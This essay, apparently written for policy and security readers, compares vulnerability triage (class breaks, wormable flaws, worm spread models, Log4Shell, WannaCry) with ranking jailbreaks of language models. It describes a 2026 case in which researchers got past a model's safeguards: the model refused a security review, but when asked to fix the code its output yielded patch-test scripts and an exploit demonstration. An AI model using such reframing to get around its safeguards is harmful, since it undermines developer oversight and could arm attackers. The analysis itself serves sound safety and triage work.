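# Class breaks, wormable exploits and severity scores as a model for ranking jailbreaks

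## Software flaws, jailbreaks and the need to rank them

Vulnerability triage is the practice, in computer security, of deciding which reported flaws to address first when there are too many to handle at once. Over about two decades, security teams have built scores, catalogues and decision rules for this purpose. Much of that work tends to prioritize flaws that an attacker can exploit many times with little extra effort each time.

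Companies that develop large language models, the programs that write text or computer code in reply to a request, now have their own queue of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards and obtain behaviour those safeguards should have blocked. In 2025 and 2026 several groups proposed scales for rating jailbreaks, and some of them used the scales for software flaws as a model. It is still unclear how well those scales suit jailbreaks, and the answer depends on what each field is ranking.

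### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent. Suppose a software package runs online shops, and a customer at one of them sees her order number in the page's web address. If she changes one digit and the shop shows her a stranger's order, including the home address, the package has a vulnerability, even if no one has ever abused it.

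An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. For the shop, it might be a short script that collects other people's orders one after another. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Here, it would be a few lines that check whether an order belongs to the customer requesting it. Every shop that hasn't installed the patch remains vulnerable.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each listed software flaw an identifier, made up of a year and a serial number, so that people can refer to the flaw by the same name. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is the flaw better known as Log4Shell, which came to light in December 2021 and let outsiders run their own code on servers that used a common logging component. The identifier does not indicate how severe a flaw is, and a minor flaw in an obscure printer driver gets the same kind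 of label as Log4Shell.

That is why triage has to come next. Suppose two people maintain the shop package, and one Monday they receive the report about order numbers, another about a misspelt date that crashes the invoice page, and thirty more. Triage means deciding which report to handle first, in this case the one about order numbers.

### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

A model's first safeguard is usually refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline requests the developer considers dangerous, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives that example and then describes a famous jailbreak from the first months of ChatGPT, nicknamed DAN for "Do Anything Now". Users could attach this passage of text to almost any forbidden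 question, on hacking, weapons or sex, and the model would answer. Other jailbreaks work for only one request or a few.

Developers then added classifiers as a second safeguard. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks any it flags as harmful. If a user asks for ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files for extortion, and the model starts to comply, a classifier can still block the answer. A jailbreak now has to get past the model and at least one classifier.

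In cybersecurity, the line between harmful and harmless requests is hard to draw because much of the work is dual use. A program's owner and an attacker may both want to find its vulnerabilities, one to patch them and the other to exploit them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign tasks such as debugging. Its classifiers also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, a buffer Anthropic calls the safety margin. A jailbreak may therefore defeat a classifier and still obtain only help with a task that Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

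The terms used in software security and in jailbreaking do not match perfectly. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in a newsletter for security practitioners, describes jailbreaks as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. In that comparison, the jailbreak is the exploit and the vulnerability is the gap in the safeguards that it uses. But people commonly use "jailbreak" to mean the gap, the technique or a single successful attempt. This ambiguity causes problems when they argue about severity, because a technique can be much worse than the one result someone got with it.

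### More flaws than people to fix them

Security teams have to rank software flaws because the CVE catalogue grows by tens of thousands of entries a year. For each report, someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge it, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. AI is increasing the number of reports. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter in June 2026 saying that AI had been finding bugs at superhuman levels since the previous year. The next month, the White House launched a federal clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, check findings and decide which repairs come first. Katie Moussouris, who founded the vulnerability-management company Luta Security, questioned whether the clearinghouse would fix the gaps in the process that recent incidents had exposed.

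There is less evidence of overload for jailbreaks, and most of it concerns what developers expect and how they are preparing. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic predicted many minor jailbreaks of its newest public model and some narrow harmful ones. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and announced a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock. These preparations suggest that Anthropic expects a steady stream of reports, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones require an immediate response, even at night.

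Either field could avoid the problem if it built systems without flaws. Software developers have tried to do this for decades. They have made whole families of flaws rarer and harder to exploit, as Resilient Cyber notes of attacks that insert commands into a database query, but they have not always eliminated those families.

The prospects for models look no better. A safeguard trained on examples has to generalize to requests the examples don't cover, and CNAS explains that no model does this correctly in every case. Resilient Cyber also cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI guardrails and concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, given the endless ways to phrase one.

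A proof of that kind shows that a successful prompt always exists, but not how long an attacker must search for it. By January 2026, according to CNAS, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of forbidden requests, although they did find lesser ones. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Developers can make jailbreaks much harder to find, but they cannot expect reports of them to stop.

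There will always be flaws, and only a limited number of people to deal with them, so some ranking will happen whether or not the people involved have agreed beforehand on how to do it. In June 2026 they had not agreed, and as a result a widely used commercial model was withdrawn.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep the public from using those abilities, so it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month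 before the launch and set a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested those safeguards and wrote a report. The fullest public description of it comes from Moussouris, who received a copy privately from Anthropic. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known CVEs and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several more manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

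One way to check that a patch works is to attempt the attack and see whether it fails. A script that does this can also be used as an exploit against anyone who has not installed the patch.

The events that followed took about a day, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat.

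Anthropic did not do so. At 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, called this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

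#### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that the guardrails that failed were those between the consumer model and the cyber capabilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. He thought it hard to call a bypass of such guardrails anything but serious.

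This argument is stronger than many of its critics acknowledged. It judges a jailbreak by how dangerous the capability behind the safeguards is. If only safeguards keep a dangerous capability from the public, and someone gets past one of them within days of the launch, an official may reasonably worry about what the next person will reach, regardless of what the first person obtained. The argument also explains why the administration left other companies' models alone. An official told Axios that none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

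The other parts of the case are weaker. Amazon's credibility supports the claim that the technique worked, which nobody seriously denied, but it doesn't show how much harm the technique could do. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, however, Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic denied that the White House had raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

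Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic "refused". Anthropic's source complained to Axios that the demand came without details. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Anthropic had at least seen a demonstration of the technique by Friday evening, since its statement that night describes one.

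#### Anthropic's case and its comparison tests

In that statement Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It wrote that the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that such a finding did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

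Fable 5's record supports the last point. According to CNAS's account of the model's documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. If the existence of any jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, Fable 5 and its competitors could hardly have stayed on the market for a day.

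Anthropic published its fuller evidence on 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. It had given the tasks in the report to other models, and Anthropic described two results:

- Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified. The company named Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as examples.
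- Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single vulnerability. It named eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

The second result is more informative because the exploit was the most alarming item in the report and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. If Haiku 4.5 could do the same job, an attacker gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5 for that demonstration instead of using the weaker model. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos and reached only into the safety margin, for routine defensive work.

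That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the tests show. They compare outputs on samples chosen by Amazon's researchers, with flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. A weak model and a strong one may do equally well on such easy material. The tests don't measure how much the same technique would have drawn out of Fable 5 on code with deep, undiscovered flaws, which is what officials feared. A Mythos-class model is supposed to outperform others on that kind of code.

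Calling the exploit "routine" also understates its seriousness. Anthropic later published a list of categories that classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, which the company intends to block in Fable 5, and fixing simple or known flaws as benign. The Amazon report seems to have contained both.

Anthropic did all of this testing itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Its post doesn't include the prompts, numbers of attempts or success rates that others would need to check the comparison. It also lacks the data to check Anthropic's claim that a retrained classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary coding.

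According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole, and its source is the company whose safeguards were tested. The newsletter Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified the 99% figure, but in the post the newsletter was discussing, Anthropic does not credit CAISI with verifying that figure or with the comparison between models.

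#### Outside views

Moussouris agreed with Anthropic and went further, arguing that the report showed no bypass at all. Defenders need a model that can fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fix matters and write a test to confirm it, so in her view a model that does this on request is working properly. She argued in Luta Security's post that nobody could meaningfully "fix" the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's later classifier gives her argument mixed support. By the company's own figures it blocked the technique, but it also led to more refusals for ordinary programmers.

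Her testimony carries weight because she has long experience coordinating vulnerability reports for Microsoft and the US government, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. That also meant nobody else could check her reading. Anthropic picked her as a reviewer, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

About 100 people signed the open letter, organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, which asked the government to lift the controls. They agreed that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but denied that these models are "uniquely good" at it, and said that GPT-5.5, Kimi and older Claude models could do similar reviews. The letter is informed evidence about what other models can do, and it agrees with Anthropic's tests on that point. It is not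 evidence about what the researchers found, because, according to Moussouris, her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon paper.

On 26 June, with the model still offline, CNAS described the severity of the jailbreak as contested and took no side. It blamed the lack of a standing process. The government had no fixed place to receive such a report, no routine for reproducing the attack and trying it on other companies' models, and no settled way to match its response to the danger. With such a process, most of the work Anthropic did in the two weeks after the shutdown would have been done before it.

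The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. CyberScoop described the settlement as an agreement with the Commerce Department to deploy the models with new guardrails. The settlement did not decide who had been right about the jailbreak. The administration could point to a fix it had asked for, and Anthropic could cite tests in which much weaker models had done the same work.

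Anthropic acknowledged in its post that developers have no agreed standard for deciding which findings are most urgent, and governments have none for deciding when to step in. Software security has had such a standard for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In July, Anthropic published a first draft of a five-level scale for jailbreaks. Any such scale needs a measure of what makes one jailbreak worse than another, which the officials and the company did not settle in June.

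## Class breaks: one flaw that opens every copy

One candidate for that measure is the number of systems that a single flaw opens. In *Class Breaks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2016) defines a class break as a vulnerability that "breaks not just one system, but an entire class of systems". One of his examples is a flaw in an operating system that gives an attacker remote control of every computer running that system. Another is a flaw in internet-connected webcams and video recorders that lets an attacker recruit them into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one person.

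Schneier had already used the term in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Slade (2004) recommended the book in a review but thought the term overlapped with ideas engineers already had, such as the single point of failure, a part whose loss brings down the whole system. The two ideas overlap, but a single point of failure is one object, while a class break can involve millions of separate objects with different owners, which fail together because they are alike.

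### How one person's skill reaches everyone

Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and Schneier points out that success with one lock doesn't guarantee success with another of the same design. A burglar therefore has to work on each lock separately.

The manufacturer of an electronic hotel lock designs it once and puts the same software in every copy, so a design mistake is in every lock. Finding the mistake takes skill and may take months, but whoever finds it can then write software that exploits it, for instance by producing a key card that opens any door. The software works without its author being involved. If the author publishes it, people who could never have found the flaw can open the doors too. If the locks are on the internet, they can do so without visiting the hotel.

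A reader of Schneier's blog, posting as PJ, objected that shared weaknesses are not unique to computers. Extreme cold and a hammer will break almost any padlock, so the whole class of padlocks is "broken", but someone still has to go to each padlock and break it. PJ concluded that the real difference is automation. That seems right, and it means that the kind of class break that worries defenders requires both a flaw in every copy and a way to exploit it on the next copy with little effort.

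Schneier compares the change to the difference between burglaries, which hit a few houses in a neighbourhood each year, and floods, which hit all of them or none. Insurers can handle both but have to plan for them differently. He also notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because attackers study defences and look for the place where they can do the most damage.

### What each further victim costs

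A simple formula describes the economics. Let F be the one-off cost of finding a flaw and writing the software to exploit it, c the cost of using that software on one more victim, and N the number of victims. The total cost is F + cN, so the average cost per victim is

F/N + c

Suppose F is $500,000, c is ten cents, and a rival who does everything by hand spends $200 per victim. All three figures are invented.

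| Victims (N) | Average cost with software | Average cost by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000.10 | $200 |
| 1,000 | $500.10 | $200 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.60 | $200 |

The software is not worth developing for ten victims. It becomes the cheaper method at about 2,500 victims, and at a million its development cost, F, adds only fifty cents to each attack. The table shows the costs for an attacker who pays for everything. Once someone publishes the software, the next attacker pays almost none of F and can attack even ten victims for about ten cents each.

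In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used this difference to explain why most internet users escape harm although many neglect basic precautions. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims less than doubles the cost. In a non-scalable, or targeted, attack, doubling the number of victims doubles the cost, because each one takes individual effort. An attacker's reward is the number of people reached, times the share who fall for the attack, times the average value taken from each victim.

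Herley's example is a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. If an attacker instead spends an hour on each person and her time is valued at the minimum wage, she can reach 386 people for the same money. To break even, she has to earn about 900,000 times as much per person as the spammer did.

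Better-crafted messages can't make up for that 900,000-fold disadvantage. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, succeeded 16% of the time and personalised ones 72%, a 4.5-fold improvement. The targeted attacker has to find people who are worth far more than average and whose wealth is visible from outside, and ignore everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives a similar example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

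This is a good argument for fixing scalable flaws first if the aim is to protect ordinary users from criminals who want money. The argument is weaker for other attackers. A spy who wants one ministry's emails doesn't need to profit from each victim, and would be willing to pay $50,000.

The argument also depends on prices from 2010. Herley calculated that personalising the spam would be profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message, which ruled out any human effort. Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade (2026), in *Attack Once, Compromise All?*, suggest that AI may have changed this because software can now do the personalising. They don't test the suggestion, but it follows from the formula. If software does work that a person used to do for each victim, c falls and a targeted attack starts to behave like a scalable one.

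### Monoculture and its critics

The potential damage from a class break depends partly on how many people use the vulnerable product. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger, Schneier and four other security specialists argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had become a danger to society. They cited one estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and another that put its market share above 97%. They called this a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one blight.

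Geer and colleagues' best point was that a backup computer protects its owner if the first one breaks down by chance, but not against an attack if both run the same flawed software. Protection against such an attack requires a different kind of computer, so they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in a government or a critical industry.

A trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case published the report, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Daniel Geer, the lead author, lost his job as chief technology officer of a security consultancy after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

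Critics objected to the cost of software diversity. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange between Geer and Aucsmith, Dave Aucsmith replied that airlines standardise their aircraft because each extra type costs money to buy, run and maintain, even though a design defect could ground every aircraft of one type.

Schneier himself later found three flaws in the original analysis, though he still held that monocultures are dangerous (*The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, 2010). First, computers that run the same software are less alike than potatoes of the same variety, because they have different firewalls, settings, antivirus programs and patches. The Storm worm, which was self-spreading malicious code, infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Second, the report had played down the cost of diversity. Third, two operating systems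 are little better than one, since real protection would take hundreds of varieties. A mixed network can even be less secure, because an attacker can get in through the weakest system on it.

The formula supports his doubts about small amounts of diversity. With the invented figures above, cutting the class from a million victims to 500,000 raises the average cost from $0.60 to $1.10, which would deter almost no one. Ten unrelated systems would limit the damage from one flaw to about a tenth of an organisation, but Bradner (2004) thought it nearly impossible to find more than three suppliers of operating systems for personal computers.

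*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about a US Air Force plan to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. (This is Fred Schneider of Cornell University, not Bruce Schneier.) It distinguishes attacks on mistakes in how a machine is set up from attacks on flaws in the software itself. Uniformity helps against the first kind, because experts can prepare one careful configuration for everybody, but it makes the second kind worse. According to the report, attackers were likely to turn to software flaws once the easy setup mistakes were gone.

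The workshop's remedy was artificial diversity, in which each computer runs the same program but arranges it differently in memory. An exploit that relies on finding something in a particular place will then often crash the program instead of taking control of it. The protection works only some of the time, and when it does, the owner still has a crashed program. Birman and Schneider (2009) later concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture combined with automated diversity was a sensible defence.

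These objections leave the idea of a class break intact but change how to estimate its size. The number of copies in use sets an upper limit on the damage, but an attacker may be able to exploit far fewer of them.

### Log4Shell and the master key

A class can include different products that share a component. Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021, was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep a running record, or log, of events such as failed logins. If the logged text contained a certain kind of reference, Log4j would look it up on another computer and could end up running code from there. An attacker only had to get a program to log something he had written, and many programs log what strangers type into them.

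An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba had reported the flaw privately in late November. A week after it became public, James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google counted more than 35,000 affected packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java components, or about 8% of the collection. A count a few days later, limited to packages that relied on the faulty part of Log4j, gave about 17,000, or 4%. Most of these packages did not use Log4j directly but depended on it through other components, sometimes several layers down.

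As a result, many organisations did not know whether their systems contained the flaw. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the episode in 2022, reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, although it had no complete record of attacks. As with the Storm worm, the number of systems at risk was a poor guide to the number of victims.

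A much older class break affects the master-keyed locks used in many offices, schools and apartment blocks, where each tenant's key opens one door and the caretaker's key opens all of them. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003) showed that in most such systems, anyone with the key to a single lock could make the master key, with little skill and without leaving evidence. Blaze tried the technique on old and new systems from half a dozen manufacturers, and it took only a few minutes each time. According to *Locks and Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2003), locksmiths and criminals had known about the technique for over a century, but nobody had discussed it in public.

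The size of this class depends on whether one counts the key or the technique. Once an intruder has made a master key, opening another door in the same building takes no extra work. That key is useless at the next building, but the technique still works there, as it does in most buildings with master-keyed locks, if he has another tenant's key and another few minutes. Someone who judged the problem by the key would badly underestimate it as a threat to one building.

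### The class that a jailbreak breaks

Millions of people may use the same language model, and those with the same kind of access use identical copies behind the same safeguards. A working jailbreak can therefore be a class break, because a prompt that gets past the safeguards for one user will often do so for others. Whoever finds it can post it online for others to copy without any skill, as happened with the DAN prompt.

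An attacker who exploits a class break in hotel locks gets into other people's rooms, but a user who jailbreaks a model gets past the safeguards only in his own conversation. Any victims are people he later harms with what he obtained. For a jailbreak, N is therefore better understood as the number of forbidden answers that people obtain with the technique, F as the work of finding the technique, and c as the effort of getting one more answer.

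A hosted model can look like a single system rather than a class. Jason Garman, another reader of Schneier's blog, raised this point about internet-connected door locks. An attacker who takes over the manufacturer's central server can open every door, but Garman noted that this isn't strictly a class break, because the attacker has broken into only one system. The cyberattack on customers of the software company Kaseya was somewhat similar. According to a report on Schneier's blog, the criminals got in through a single service provider and demanded $70 million to unlock the data of 1,500 customers.

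A jailbreak differs from both of these attacks because it doesn't give anyone control of the developer's servers. Each user has to get past the safeguards again, just as each burglar has to use the key card again. So the comparison with many identical locks fits better, even though the developer has only one set of safeguards to repair.

The class is less obvious for a jailbreak. It could be the users who can repeat the jailbreak, the requests it unblocks or the models it works on.

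Users are the closest match to Schneier's meaning, since each has access to an identical copy. But counting them does little to distinguish jailbreaks, because almost any technique that someone can write down will be available to everyone with the same access. How many users can carry out a technique depends mainly on how much skill it still requires. For example, not every user could have carried out the manual steps in Amazon's test of Fable 5.

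Jailbreaks differ much more in the range of requests they work on than in the number of copies they affect, and the labels "universal" and "narrow" refer to that range. But requests are not identical in the way that hotel locks are. A safeguard may handle two dangerous questions quite differently, so a technique that works on one request has to be tested on the others.

If a technique works on models from several companies, it resembles Log4Shell, which affected many unrelated products, and no single company can fix it for everyone. Anthropic's comparison tests don't show whether Amazon's finding was of this kind, because Anthropic checked what other models could do without a bypass, not whether the technique would defeat their safeguards.

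A method from research on electronic voting helps to distinguish these counts. Hetzel and colleagues measure how many units an attacker affects each time he breaks one of the assumptions that a system's security depends on, so they must first decide what the units are. For example, they compare two ways of confirming that a digital key belongs to the person it names. If everyone trusts one central authority, an attacker who steals its secret key can deceive all the users. In a "web of trust", people vouch for one another's keys instead. In a real network with 39,796 keys, 965 others backed the most widely trusted key, so the researchers roughly estimate that its theft would directly affect about 2.4% of participants. The method does not measure how badly an attack affects each unit.

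The same method can give opposite answers for a single jailbreak technique. Suppose a developer blocks 200 kinds of request, and someone publishes a prompt that unlocks three of them for anyone who pastes it in. The prompt breaks 1.5% of the class if we count kinds of request, but all of it if we count users. Anthropic was counting requests when it called Amazon's finding "narrow, non-universal", and it could have been right about that even if every user of Fable 5 could ask the model to fix some code.

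## Wormable flaws and how fast they spread

A worm is malicious code that uses each computer it infects to attack others. A flaw is wormable if it lets such code pass from machine to machine with no human action. In the formula F/N + c, c is the attacker's cost for each further victim, and it falls almost to zero because the victims' own computers do most of the work.

### What makes a flaw wormable

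Microsoft applied the word in May 2019 to BlueKeep, a flaw in the part of older Windows versions that lets people operate a computer from a distance. Microsoft's *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) gave two reasons: an attacker could exploit the flaw without logging in, and nobody at the other computer had to do anything. In practice a worm needs more than that. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, analysed several worms of 2001, and their cases and Microsoft's together suggest five conditions:

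- The worm can reach the vulnerable program over a network. A firewall that blocks incoming connections keeps a worm out, but a single infected machine inside is enough to get around it. Code Red II, a worm from August 2001, mostly attacked addresses close to its own, so it spread fast inside an organisation once it had passed the firewall.
- The attacker doesn't need to log in. Some computers with the BlueKeep flaw had a setting that required a login first. This protected them against a worm, though an attacker with a valid password could still get in.
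- No user has to act. If each victim must open an attachment, the worm has to wait for people to read their email, and some of them will delete it.
- The exploit reliably runs the attacker's code. Code Red II took over machines with Windows 2000 but only crashed those with Windows NT, and a crashed machine can't infect anything.
- There are many reachable targets. A worm that tries addresses at random wastes nearly all its attempts if few of them lead to a vulnerable machine.

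A required login or a closed network route can stop a worm, while an unreliable exploit, fewer targets or a need for clicks usually only slows it down. A worm may have more than one way in. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, probably used at least five, including email attachments and infected web pages, so it could often get past a firewall by email.

Even when a flaw is suitable for a worm, mistakes in the worm's code can limit its spread. The first version of Code Red, in July 2001, generated the same list of random addresses on every machine, so all the copies attacked the same computers and few others. Six days later someone released a version without the bug, and it infected more than 359,000 machines in a day.

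### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Staniford and colleagues described Code Red's spread with an equation that epidemiologists use for infections. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Let K be the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when almost all the others are still clean. Later, some attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and only the share 1 − a can produce new infections. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

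da/dt = K·a(1 − a)

The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. At first the number of infections doubles every 0.69/K hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), then growth slows as fewer uninfected targets remain. The model assumes that infected machines pick targets at random and all attack at the same rate, and that nobody patches or cleans a machine during the outbreak.

For a worm that picks addresses at random, K is the number of addresses each copy tries per unit of time, multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, is a good test of this. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, estimated that each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second early on, and they counted about 75,000 infected machines. The internet of the time had 2³² addresses,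 or about 4.3 billion. That gives

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.07 per second

and a doubling time of 0.69/0.07, or about 10 seconds. The doubling time that Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* was 8.5 seconds, give or take one. The count of 75,000 was a minimum, because a bug in the worm hid some infected machines from the researchers. About 88,000 would explain the difference. (The same report also puts K at 7 per minute, but in this model that implies a doubling time of 6 seconds, so the two figures don't fit together.)

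The table applies the model to Slammer and Code Red, starting from one infected machine. The last row is a hypothetical worm that scans as fast as Slammer but has a less common target.

| Worm | Vulnerable machines | K | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | 359,000 | 1.8 per hour | 23 minutes | 8 hours |
| Code Red, 1 August 2001 | about 140,000 | 0.7 per hour | 1 hour | 20 hours |
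| Slammer | 75,000 | 0.07 per second | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Slammer's speed, rarer software | 20,000 | 0.02 per second | 37 seconds | 11 minutes |

Staniford and colleagues estimated both values of K for Code Red by fitting the curve to the attacks that one organisation recorded. Moore and colleagues give a longer doubling time, 37 minutes, so the table's times are rough. The worm switched itself off after 19 July and started again on 1 August with the same code. K had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that a little under 40% of the vulnerable servers remained. Each owner who installed the patch had protected their own server and slightly slowed the worm's spread to others.

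Slammer spread much faster than Code Red because its code fitted into one small packet, which an infected machine could send without waiting for a reply. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a response. This speed made even flaws in unpopular software worth attacking. Moore and colleagues write that attackers had previously seen little point in writing worms for groups of fewer than 20,000 machines, because a random attempt so rarely finds one.

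After the first minute or so, Slammer spread more slowly than the model predicted. At 4,000 attempts a second each, 75,000 copies would have made 300 million attempts a second, but the total levelled off at a little over 55 million because the worm had used up the available bandwidth. It still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre near Seattle.

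Many network operators had blocked Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but protected almost no one, because the worm had already reached nearly all its targets. Adding cleanup to the model shows that a manual response would have been too slow. If owners clean and patch infected machines at a rate r, the outbreak can grow only if K is larger than r, which means that each infected machine infects, on average, more than one other before someone cleans it. Owners would have needed to clean a machine within about 33 minutes of infection, on average, to hold back Code Red in July, and within 14 seconds to hold back Slammer.

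The best reason to prioritize wormable flaws is that a fast worm spreads before defenders can react, so only patches installed beforehand help. With most other flaws, a defender who has waited too long to patch can still react when the first attacks appear.

### WannaCry and the two months before it

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released several exploits, including EternalBlue, which used the flaws Microsoft had fixed. WannaCry began spreading with EternalBlue on 12 May, 59 days after the patch and four weeks after the leak.

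WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. In England, the worm locked devices at 34 of the National Health Service's 236 hospital and other health trusts. Another 46 were not counted as infected but reported disruption, often because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. Staff cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

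Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch but hadn't. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts about patching in March and April, the first of them two months before the attack. The health department had no formal way to check whether anyone had followed the alerts, and thousands of machines were still vulnerable when the attack came.

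The National Audit Office found that better-managed firewalls would also have kept the worm out, even where machines were unpatched. The damage could have been worse, but on the first evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the worm that stopped it from locking more devices. The size of the WannaCry outbreak therefore reflects some luck as well as the severity of the flaw.

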